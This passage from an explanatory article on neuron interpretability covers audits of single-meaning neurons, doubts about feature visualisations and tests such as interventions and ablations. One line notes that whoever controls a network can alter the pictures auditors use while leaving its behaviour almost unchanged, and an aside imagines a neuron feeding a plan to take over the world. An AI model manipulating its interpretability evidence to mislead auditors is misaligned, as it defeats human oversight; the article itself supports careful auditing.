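How strongly each image activates the neuron also matters. If a pool table activated it only a tenth as strongly as a cat does, "V shape" would describe a necessary feature but not everything the neuron responds to. Whiskers and shiny metal might still add to the activation. Furry legs, which *Zoom In* listed alongside the faces and cars, are also less obviously V-shaped than a face. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape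 as their common feature.

Even the weaker version changes how someone should read the display. The label "V-shaped outline, often a cat or a car" makes it unsurprising that the neuron appears in the list for a parked car. A row of pictures showing a cat, a car and the corner of a pool table would suggest the shape without a label, but the optimised image of a cat alone would not.

Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such pose neurons, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he can't understand a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without listing nouns. He also describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses encoded in Base64 and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali, which also led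 back to "pr".

Searching until a theme turns up can produce a false one. The annotators in the BERT study found themes as readily for random directions as for neurons, and a determined person can probably find a connection between any nine photographs. A theme is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts the neuron's response to images that weren't used to come up with it, as the V shape did for the pool table.

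### Recursive generalisation

Some mixtures have no single property behind them. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

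Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its snippets with "iy" and its snippets with "do it yourself" were unrelated. They are connected by an intermediate step, "diy", which snapshots from different stages of training would reveal. For neurons like this one, a row of small multiples arranged by training time can explain a connection that isn't clear from a single grid.

Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about small networks. If a network combines unrelated things when it runs out of neurons, a smaller network should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. Larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds of car in its place.

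These networks had a modified design. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but he puts the share at 99% to 100% after he applied later architectural improvements without changing the training data or network size. He attributes the problem to the original design's poor handling of its deep layers rather than to a shortage of neurons. When he retrained the original design, its last layers were again hard to interpret, and the least interpretable neurons he followed were starting to respond to neighbouring features.

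This is more informative than looking at one neuron again, because he changed the suspected cause and the neurons changed too. But the percentages depend on what counts as easily interpretable, and we can't infer how language models behave from one family of image networks.

In the essay, Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Later neurons were supposed to recover the car feature from those neurons. Cammarata says that none do, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit of this kind. This doesn't refute superposition in general, which Elhage and colleagues produced on purpose in tiny networks.

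### Counting neurons with one main job

For language models, the essay relies on audits in which researchers and AI tools examine a sample of neurons and judge what each one does. The counts from these audits don't all measure the same thing.

| Model and year of the audit | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
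| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Sampled neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron that can be positive or negative has two poles, and the audit judges them separately. The neuron mentioned earlier, which responds positively to the Python keyword "for" and negatively to the function "sorted", could therefore pass twice, although it responds to two things. This is reasonable if a display gives each sign its own row of snippets, but it would be misleading in a display that sorts neurons by the absolute size of their activation and gives each a single picture.

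A pole passes if it responds mainly to one thing, and minor responses to related things don't count against it. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how far down the activation range the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic to other voyages and steam engines. If only strong activations count, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

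The invented ear-and-handbag channel shows how much the threshold can matter. An auditor who looks only at the strongest activations would accept it as an ear detector, but one who also looks at weaker ones has to decide whether a leather handbag counts as related to a drooping ear.

### Is it really a rise from 1.7% to 90%?

The 2023 figure comes from an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the team scored the explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, because the explanation was poor, or because the predictions were inaccurate. The new audits test whether a neuron or pole has one main job. thezvi, who thinks the essay is important, says the earlier 1.7% and the new 90% are not directly comparable.

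GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% in the second audit must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both. Chance explains little of the rise, because the margin of error for a random sample of 500 is only about 4 percentage points. Scoring the new explanations by the old method would show how much of the rise comes from better tools.

The remaining gap between 70% and 90% is just as hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B is newer and larger, which might make its neurons more specific, as Cammarata argues. But the audit also split only Qwen3-32B's neurons into poles. If 90% of poles pass and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles pass in only 81% of neurons.

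### The dispute over "clean"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata replies in a note to the essay that he doesn't think a single score is very important, and that he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those things as similar even if a person doesn't see how.

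This is a fair answer to complaints about the exact percentage, but someone still has to judge whether the meanings are related, and that judgment is loose. A judge who already knows that "iy" and "do it yourself" belong to the same neuron will look for a connection. In a stricter, blind test, judges could see a neuron's main examples beside several possible offshoots, only one of them real, and try to pick out the real one.

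Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that people who understand part of what a neuron does may not be able to rule out a further role. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The essay argues in response that explanations constrain one another, as the entries in a crossword do, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. That is plausible, but the analogy may not fully hold, because a crossword has a known number of squares and a single solution.

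*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate doesn't contradict the audits, since a person could correctly name every neuron's main function and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

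### The companion paper

In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons on each token. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, instead of asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then clustered these connections into modes, which are the roles the neuron plays. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

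Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. Their criterion is firmer than the essay's because it takes the connections from the network rather than from a reader's sense of what is related. Their claim is also more modest, since they state that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have more than one meaning.

They support ignoring weak activations with an experiment that kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 2.9%. The weak activations that complicate a neuron's meaning therefore seem to matter little to the model's predictions on average, though they could still matter on the rare inputs where a weak response is the only sign of something.

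AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. These predictions were right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. The test is easy in one respect because random text seldom contains anything close to what the neuron responds to, so a description that said "American states" instead of "Colorado" would often pass.

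The choice of text also matters because modes found in ordinary text may not include what a neuron does in new situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in such situations.

### Related tests by other groups

inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models but not the audit of main jobs. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. For a display, the number matters more than the share. A list of the active neurons gets longer as models grow, even if every entry in it becomes easier to read.

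Arora and colleagues found that describing a language model's computations takes about as many neurons as SAE features. If so, switching to SAE features doesn't necessarily reduce the number of units to display, and the case for them depends on whether each feature is clearer than a neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron that contributes "cat" on one text and "car" on another wouldn't be counted in that figure, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

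One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two snippets look unrelated, and the automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't connect them. But in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which fits both the Gospel's author and the tool, John the Ripper. Printing the words a neuron promotes beside the snippets would let a reader see this connection at once.

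## Checking an interpretation against the neuron's behaviour

A neuron's pictures give readers an idea of what the neuron detects, and the idea can feel convincing whether or not it is right. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list three assumptions that such pictures encourage:

- The picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour.
- The neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of what the network does.
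- The neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's behaviour.

Above all, the pictures in a display need to be representative of what the neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos show how this can fail with an example from Ferenc Huszár. A neuron responds to random noise that looks like television static, but an optimiser searching for the image that activates it most may return a plain grey square.

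This can happen because the most probable image isn't a typical one, just as 100 heads in a row isn't a typical result for a coin biased towards heads. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image varies randomly around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most probable image is plain grey, but a typical image is about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, away from it. If the neuron's activation rises with an image's probability, the optimiser finds the plain grey image, although almost none of the images that excite the neuron in practice look like it.

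Leavitt and Morcos recommend being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and turning the idea it suggests into a claim that an experiment could disprove. "This channel is about dogs" is too vague to test, but an experiment could disprove "This channel will fire more strongly for dogs with drooping ears than for dogs with pointed ears."

### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

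Feature visualisations are supposed to explain how a network processes photographs, so a picture made for the "cat" output should activate many of the same earlier detectors as a photograph of a cat. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 with pictures made by the 2017 method. They chose the outputs of the last layer because it is clear what those units should detect.

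For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph paired with an optimised image of its class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations for each image and calculates how well the two rankings agree. They then rescaled the result:

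score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Each s is the average correlation for one kind of pair. The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. If the average correlations were 0.30 for two cat photographs, 0.20 for a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.21 for a cat photograph and the optimised cat image, the score would be (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1.

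Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity scores were close to 0. An optimised image of a cat produced activations no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose in the last third, but similar activations there don't prove that the network computed them in the same way.

Some mismatch is harmless, since an optimised image can show the right object despite odd colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. The scores are less reliable in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more similar than photographs of different classes, because dividing by that small difference magnifies noise. The test also covered only one network and ten classes, with ten pictures per class.

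Someone checking a hidden channel could adapt the test by replacing the class photographs with the channel's top photographs. A quicker check for an output class is to give the picture back to the network and see which class it chooses. When Görgün and colleagues did this with ResNet50, the network chose the intended class for only 21% of pictures from the 2017 recipe and 29% of those from MACO. It did so for 99.9% of pictures from VITAL, as we would expect, since VITAL matches activations on real photographs.

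A picture that fails these checks may still suggest a good hypothesis, but photographs are then a safer basis for testing it. Even a picture that passes can be incomplete. For example, the network could process a picture of a drooping ear exactly as it would a photograph, but the picture wouldn't show that handbags activate the same channel.

People with access to a network can alter the pictures used to interpret its neurons while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on pictures alone.

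### Different neurons can share the same pictures

Even perfect pictures of what activates a neuron most and least don't show how it responds to most inputs. For example, two channels could respond as follows to photographs of dogs whose ears range from fully upright (0) to fully drooping (1).

| Droop of the ears | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
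| 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two channels, A and B, have activations that range from 0 to 10, and both reach their minimum for an upright ear and their maximum for a fully drooping one. For a half-drooping ear, A's activation is 0 and B's is 10. A viewer who saw only pictures of the two extremes couldn't tell the channels apart, so they would have to make the same prediction for both, and it would be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. A viewer who knew the range could guarantee an error of no more than 5 without any pictures, by always guessing 5.

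Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any unit and any rule that predicts activations from a unit's highest and lowest points, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the activation range on some input. No such rule is guaranteed to predict even whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't reduce the unavoidable error. Neither does knowing that its activation never falls as the ears droop further, which is true of both A and B. The error may shrink to a quarter of the range if the activation curve can only bend upwards, as A's does. The extremes determine the whole function only if it is very simple, such as a straight line with a single input.

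When a neuron has two inputs, even a linear response can be ambiguous. Suppose one neuron's activation rises with the amount of ear in an image, while another's falls with the amount of wheel. Both reach their maximum on an ear without a wheel and their minimum on a wheel without an ear. A photograph of a dog beside a car would distinguish them, because it would fully activate the first neuron and leave the second silent.

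The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that pictures usually mislead. Trained networks might seldom contain units that would mislead a sensible viewer. Geirhos and colleagues say a network could easily learn their counterexamples, which are simple functions, but they leave open how often training produces them. The theorem is compatible with the prediction experiments in which people did better than chance, especially since those experiments mostly used photographs from the extremes of the activation range.

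The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. As a first test, Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the optimiser's path bent between a photograph and the optimised image. Units with straighter paths tended to be easier for people to interpret. The correlation between bending and people's scores was modest, at −0.36, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

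Two neurons can have the same ten most strongly activating photographs and still respond differently to others, so replacing optimised images with top photographs doesn't avoid the problem. Sampling photographs from across the activation range helps more. A single photograph of a half-drooping ear would distinguish A from B.

### Predicting new activations

The next check is to use the interpretation to predict the neuron's activations for photographs that weren't used to form it. The interpretation has to stay fixed during the test, because someone who can revise it after each result can make it fit anything.

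*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that almost all existing methods for scoring neuron descriptions use the presence of a concept to predict when a neuron will fire. They differ in how they compare those predictions with the neuron's activations.

One common score, intersection over union (IoU), requires a threshold that divides activations into firing and not firing. Suppose the 10 strongest of 1,000 new photographs count as firing, the description fits 20, and 8 are in both groups. The two groups contain 10 + 20 − 8 = 22 different photographs, so the IoU is 8/22, or 0.36. A high threshold can hide a second meaning. If only the ear-and-handbag channel's thousand strongest photographs count as firing, every handbag counts as not firing, so the handbags don't lower the score for the description "drooping ear".

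Correlation uses the actual activations instead. Here are five invented photographs for the same channel, each marked 1 if a description predicts firing and 0 if it doesn't.

| New photograph | Activation | "Drooping ear" | "Drooping ear or leather handbag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant basset hound | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leather handbag | 5 | 0 | 1 |

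The correlation is 0.53 for the shorter description and 0.79 for the longer one. The improvement depends entirely on including the handbag in the test, so the new photographs need to cover the whole activation range and include near misses. Some should also come from a second dataset.

An interpretation's score is easier to judge next to the score of a simple alternative. If "dog" predicts the neuron's activations as well as "drooping ear" does, the test gives no reason to prefer the more specific description.

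### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Predicting a neuron's activations can't show which of two things it responds to if they always occur together, such as a bird and its branch. One way to tell them apart is to change the feature inside the network and see what changes in the image.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do this for sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers. Their method represents each patch of a photograph by a vector **h** and works as follows:

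1. Record the feature's activation z in every patch.
2. Select the patches that together account for at least 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four.
3. Change the vector of each selected patch to **h′** = **h** + (γ − 1)z**w**, where **w** is the feature's direction.
4. Run the changed vectors through the rest of the network, then through a decoder trained to turn patch vectors back into an image.
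5. Compare images made with the feature weakened and strengthened.

γ (gamma) scales the feature's strength. If **h** is (2, 1), z is 3 and **w** is (0.5, 0), doubling the feature with γ = 2 gives (3.5, 1), and removing it with γ = 0 gives (0.5, 1). The formula adds only the change in this feature to the original vector, so the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding the patch don't affect the result.

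In one example, the photographs that activated a feature most and least suggested that it was related to pale tail feathers, but it might also have responded to the tail's position or to flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter in the redrawn image, which supported the colour interpretation.

They then measured whether such images help to predict activations. Each benchmark contained 1,000 features, with five pairs of new photographs per feature. The network's overall representations of the two photographs in a pair were similar, but one photograph activated the feature much more than the other. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of the feature and predicted which photograph would activate the feature more. Matching the photographs makes it harder to succeed by recognising broad categories, which was possible in the earlier tests with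 people.

The table shows the results for features of DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation given to the judge | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and weak examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Top and weak examples and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

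On NABirds, adding weak examples to the top ones raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and then adding interventions raised it by another 1.8. Weak examples are also much easier to obtain than interventions, so a display should include them first. Even with the fullest explanation, the judge could decide only about half of the pairs, assuming the rest were guesses.

Adding interventions to top and weak examples raised the judge's accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. But for the same combination, adding interventions to top examples alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the stronger photograph easier to identify even without interventions. That could explain why interventions didn't help, but not why they lowered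 accuracy. Some of the redrawn images may have misled the judge.

Redrawn images can be wrong. Gu and colleagues fed them back into the network to check whether the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction. It had in only 64.4% of cases for features of individual patches, and in 87.0% for features of a special token that summarises the whole image. They changed the token's features indirectly, by adjusting many patch features together.

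Anyone using the method should therefore repeat this check for each redrawn image and ignore those that fail. The decoder also learned from real images, so it may add details of its own, as the generator did when it drew whole bell peppers.

A smaller experiment with 200 features compared pictures with words. The judge was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all the pictures, and 67.1% of the time when it saw only a one-sentence description written from them. The description probably left out useful detail, though the judge could also have matched photographs by appearance without working out what the feature meant.

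The same descriptions show that an improvement can appear on one test but not on another. Descriptions based on all the evidence led to better predictions than those based on top examples alone (67.1% versus 62.9%). But a score that used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the highlighted image regions barely changed, ranging from 0.202 to 0.204.

### Generating images from a description

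Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and create new inputs that fit the description. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers.

Ji and colleagues first discard neurons that don't respond selectively, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 photographs that activate it most, crop them to the active region and group similar crops. They use CLIP to pick the two phrases from a prepared list that best fit each group, and an image generator to draw pictures of each phrase. They then calculate the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do.

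The photographs that most strongly activated neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 made both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seem reasonable interpretations. Generated pictures helped distinguish between them, with an activation rate of 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

The new method's average activation rate across a ResNet-50 was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Part of this lead comes from a verification step, which discards every phrase that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average. If four phrases scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their average would be 0.55, and discarding the last two would raise it to 0.85. Without verification, the method scored 72.9%, so removing low scores accounts for nearly half of its lead. Removing bad labels helps someone reading a display, but it may leave some neurons with fewer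 labels or none.

A high activation rate shows that the described thing activates the neuron, but not that nothing else does. For the ear-and-handbag channel, which fires on 1% of photographs, almost any noticeable response would exceed the threshold. The phrase "drooping ear" could score close to 100% without revealing that the channel also responds to handbags. "Spaniel" could also score highly, even though it is too specific.

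The generated pictures must also resemble the images the network normally receives. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. Ji and colleagues show that the generator's pictures differed from real aerial images in viewpoint and texture. A low score in such a case may be due to a poor picture rather than a wrong description.

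### Does the network rely on the neuron?

A correct description of what makes a neuron fire doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the network. Assuming that it does is the second of the assumptions Leavitt and Morcos identify. The usual way to test a neuron's contribution is to set its activation to zero and measure how much the network's performance drops.

Ji and colleagues removed neuron 39 of the ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes, and the network became less accurate mostly on cats and their relatives. This supports the description better than a general drop in accuracy would, because removing a neuron that responds to cats' eyes should mainly affect how well the network recognises those animals.

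A well-known neuron in a language model tracks whether a review is positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing it had little effect on the model's ability to detect sentiment. Other neurons may carry the same information, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the description is wrong or that the network doesn't use the property.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such a test more informative. They start with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could disprove because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak. Their strongest version predicts that removing curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will reduce it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis,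 that the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons, in which case removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

A claim about the cause of a behaviour needs a unit that stays the same from test to test, a predictable effect when someone changes it, and a clear criterion for failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that even intervention-based methods often fall short of this standard. Predictable effects can be hard to obtain. For example, Gu and colleagues found 64.4% agreement for patch features.

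### Curve detectors: a worked example

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is still the most thorough check of a few neurons. It examined ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 whose pictures showed curves at different angles. The researchers expected this to take a week, but it took months.

"Curve Detectors" separates four claims that can be confused when someone says "this neuron detects curves". The first is that curves cause the neuron to fire, rather than merely accompanying the cause. The second is that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes and colours, not only a few. The third is that it has no second, unrelated role. The fourth is that the ten neurons studied in the paper together cover every angle. Each claim needed its own evidence.

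For neuron 3b:379, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing their activations. The images came from evenly spaced bands of activation. Almost all the strongly activating images showed curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weakly activating images showed no obvious curve.

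To judge how much the weak activations mattered, the team weighted the images by activation. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. They found subtle curves in many of the unlabelled images by tracing which earlier detectors had excited the neuron. This explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large share to explain after the fact, and people who expect curves may see them in faint traces.

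Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so a grid of top examples could have suggested a clock detector. To test this, the team drew plain curves on a computer so they could change one property at a time. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings contained no hands or numerals, so clocks couldn't explain the response. Changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect on the activation.

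The drawings also tested whether the neuron would respond to any shape at the right orientation, since it responded weakly to some straight edges. The team drew two straight lines meeting at a corner and gradually rounded the corner off. The neuron fired more strongly the rounder the shape became, as we would expect of a curve detector.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a similar correction for neurons that often fire at the edges of objects. They also fire where fine detail meets a smooth area, even where no object ends, so "edge of an object" is the wrong description.

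Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a curve neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so a description that works well on average can still fail on a particular image. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looked like another curve detector, but with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted circle" is a better description. The puzzling responses were evidence that the first label was wrong, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss them as noise.

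### A checklist

Few people can spend months on ten neurons, but most of these checks also work on a small scale. The cheapest come first:

1. **Write down a prediction that could fail.** This exposes descriptions so vague that they fit any result.
2. **Give the optimised image back to the network and compare its activations with those for photographs.** This catches pictures that the network processes in an unusual way.
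3. **Predict the activations of new photographs, including weak examples and near misses.** This catches descriptions that are too broad, too narrow or incomplete.
4. **Strengthen and weaken the feature, then check that the redrawn image changes its activation as intended.** This can separate properties that occur together in photographs, and the second part catches faulty redrawings.
5. **Generate or draw images that vary one property at a time.** This catches companions mistaken for causes, such as the clocks.
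6. **Remove the neuron and see which outputs suffer.** This catches the assumption that a neuron matters to the network just because its pictures are clear.
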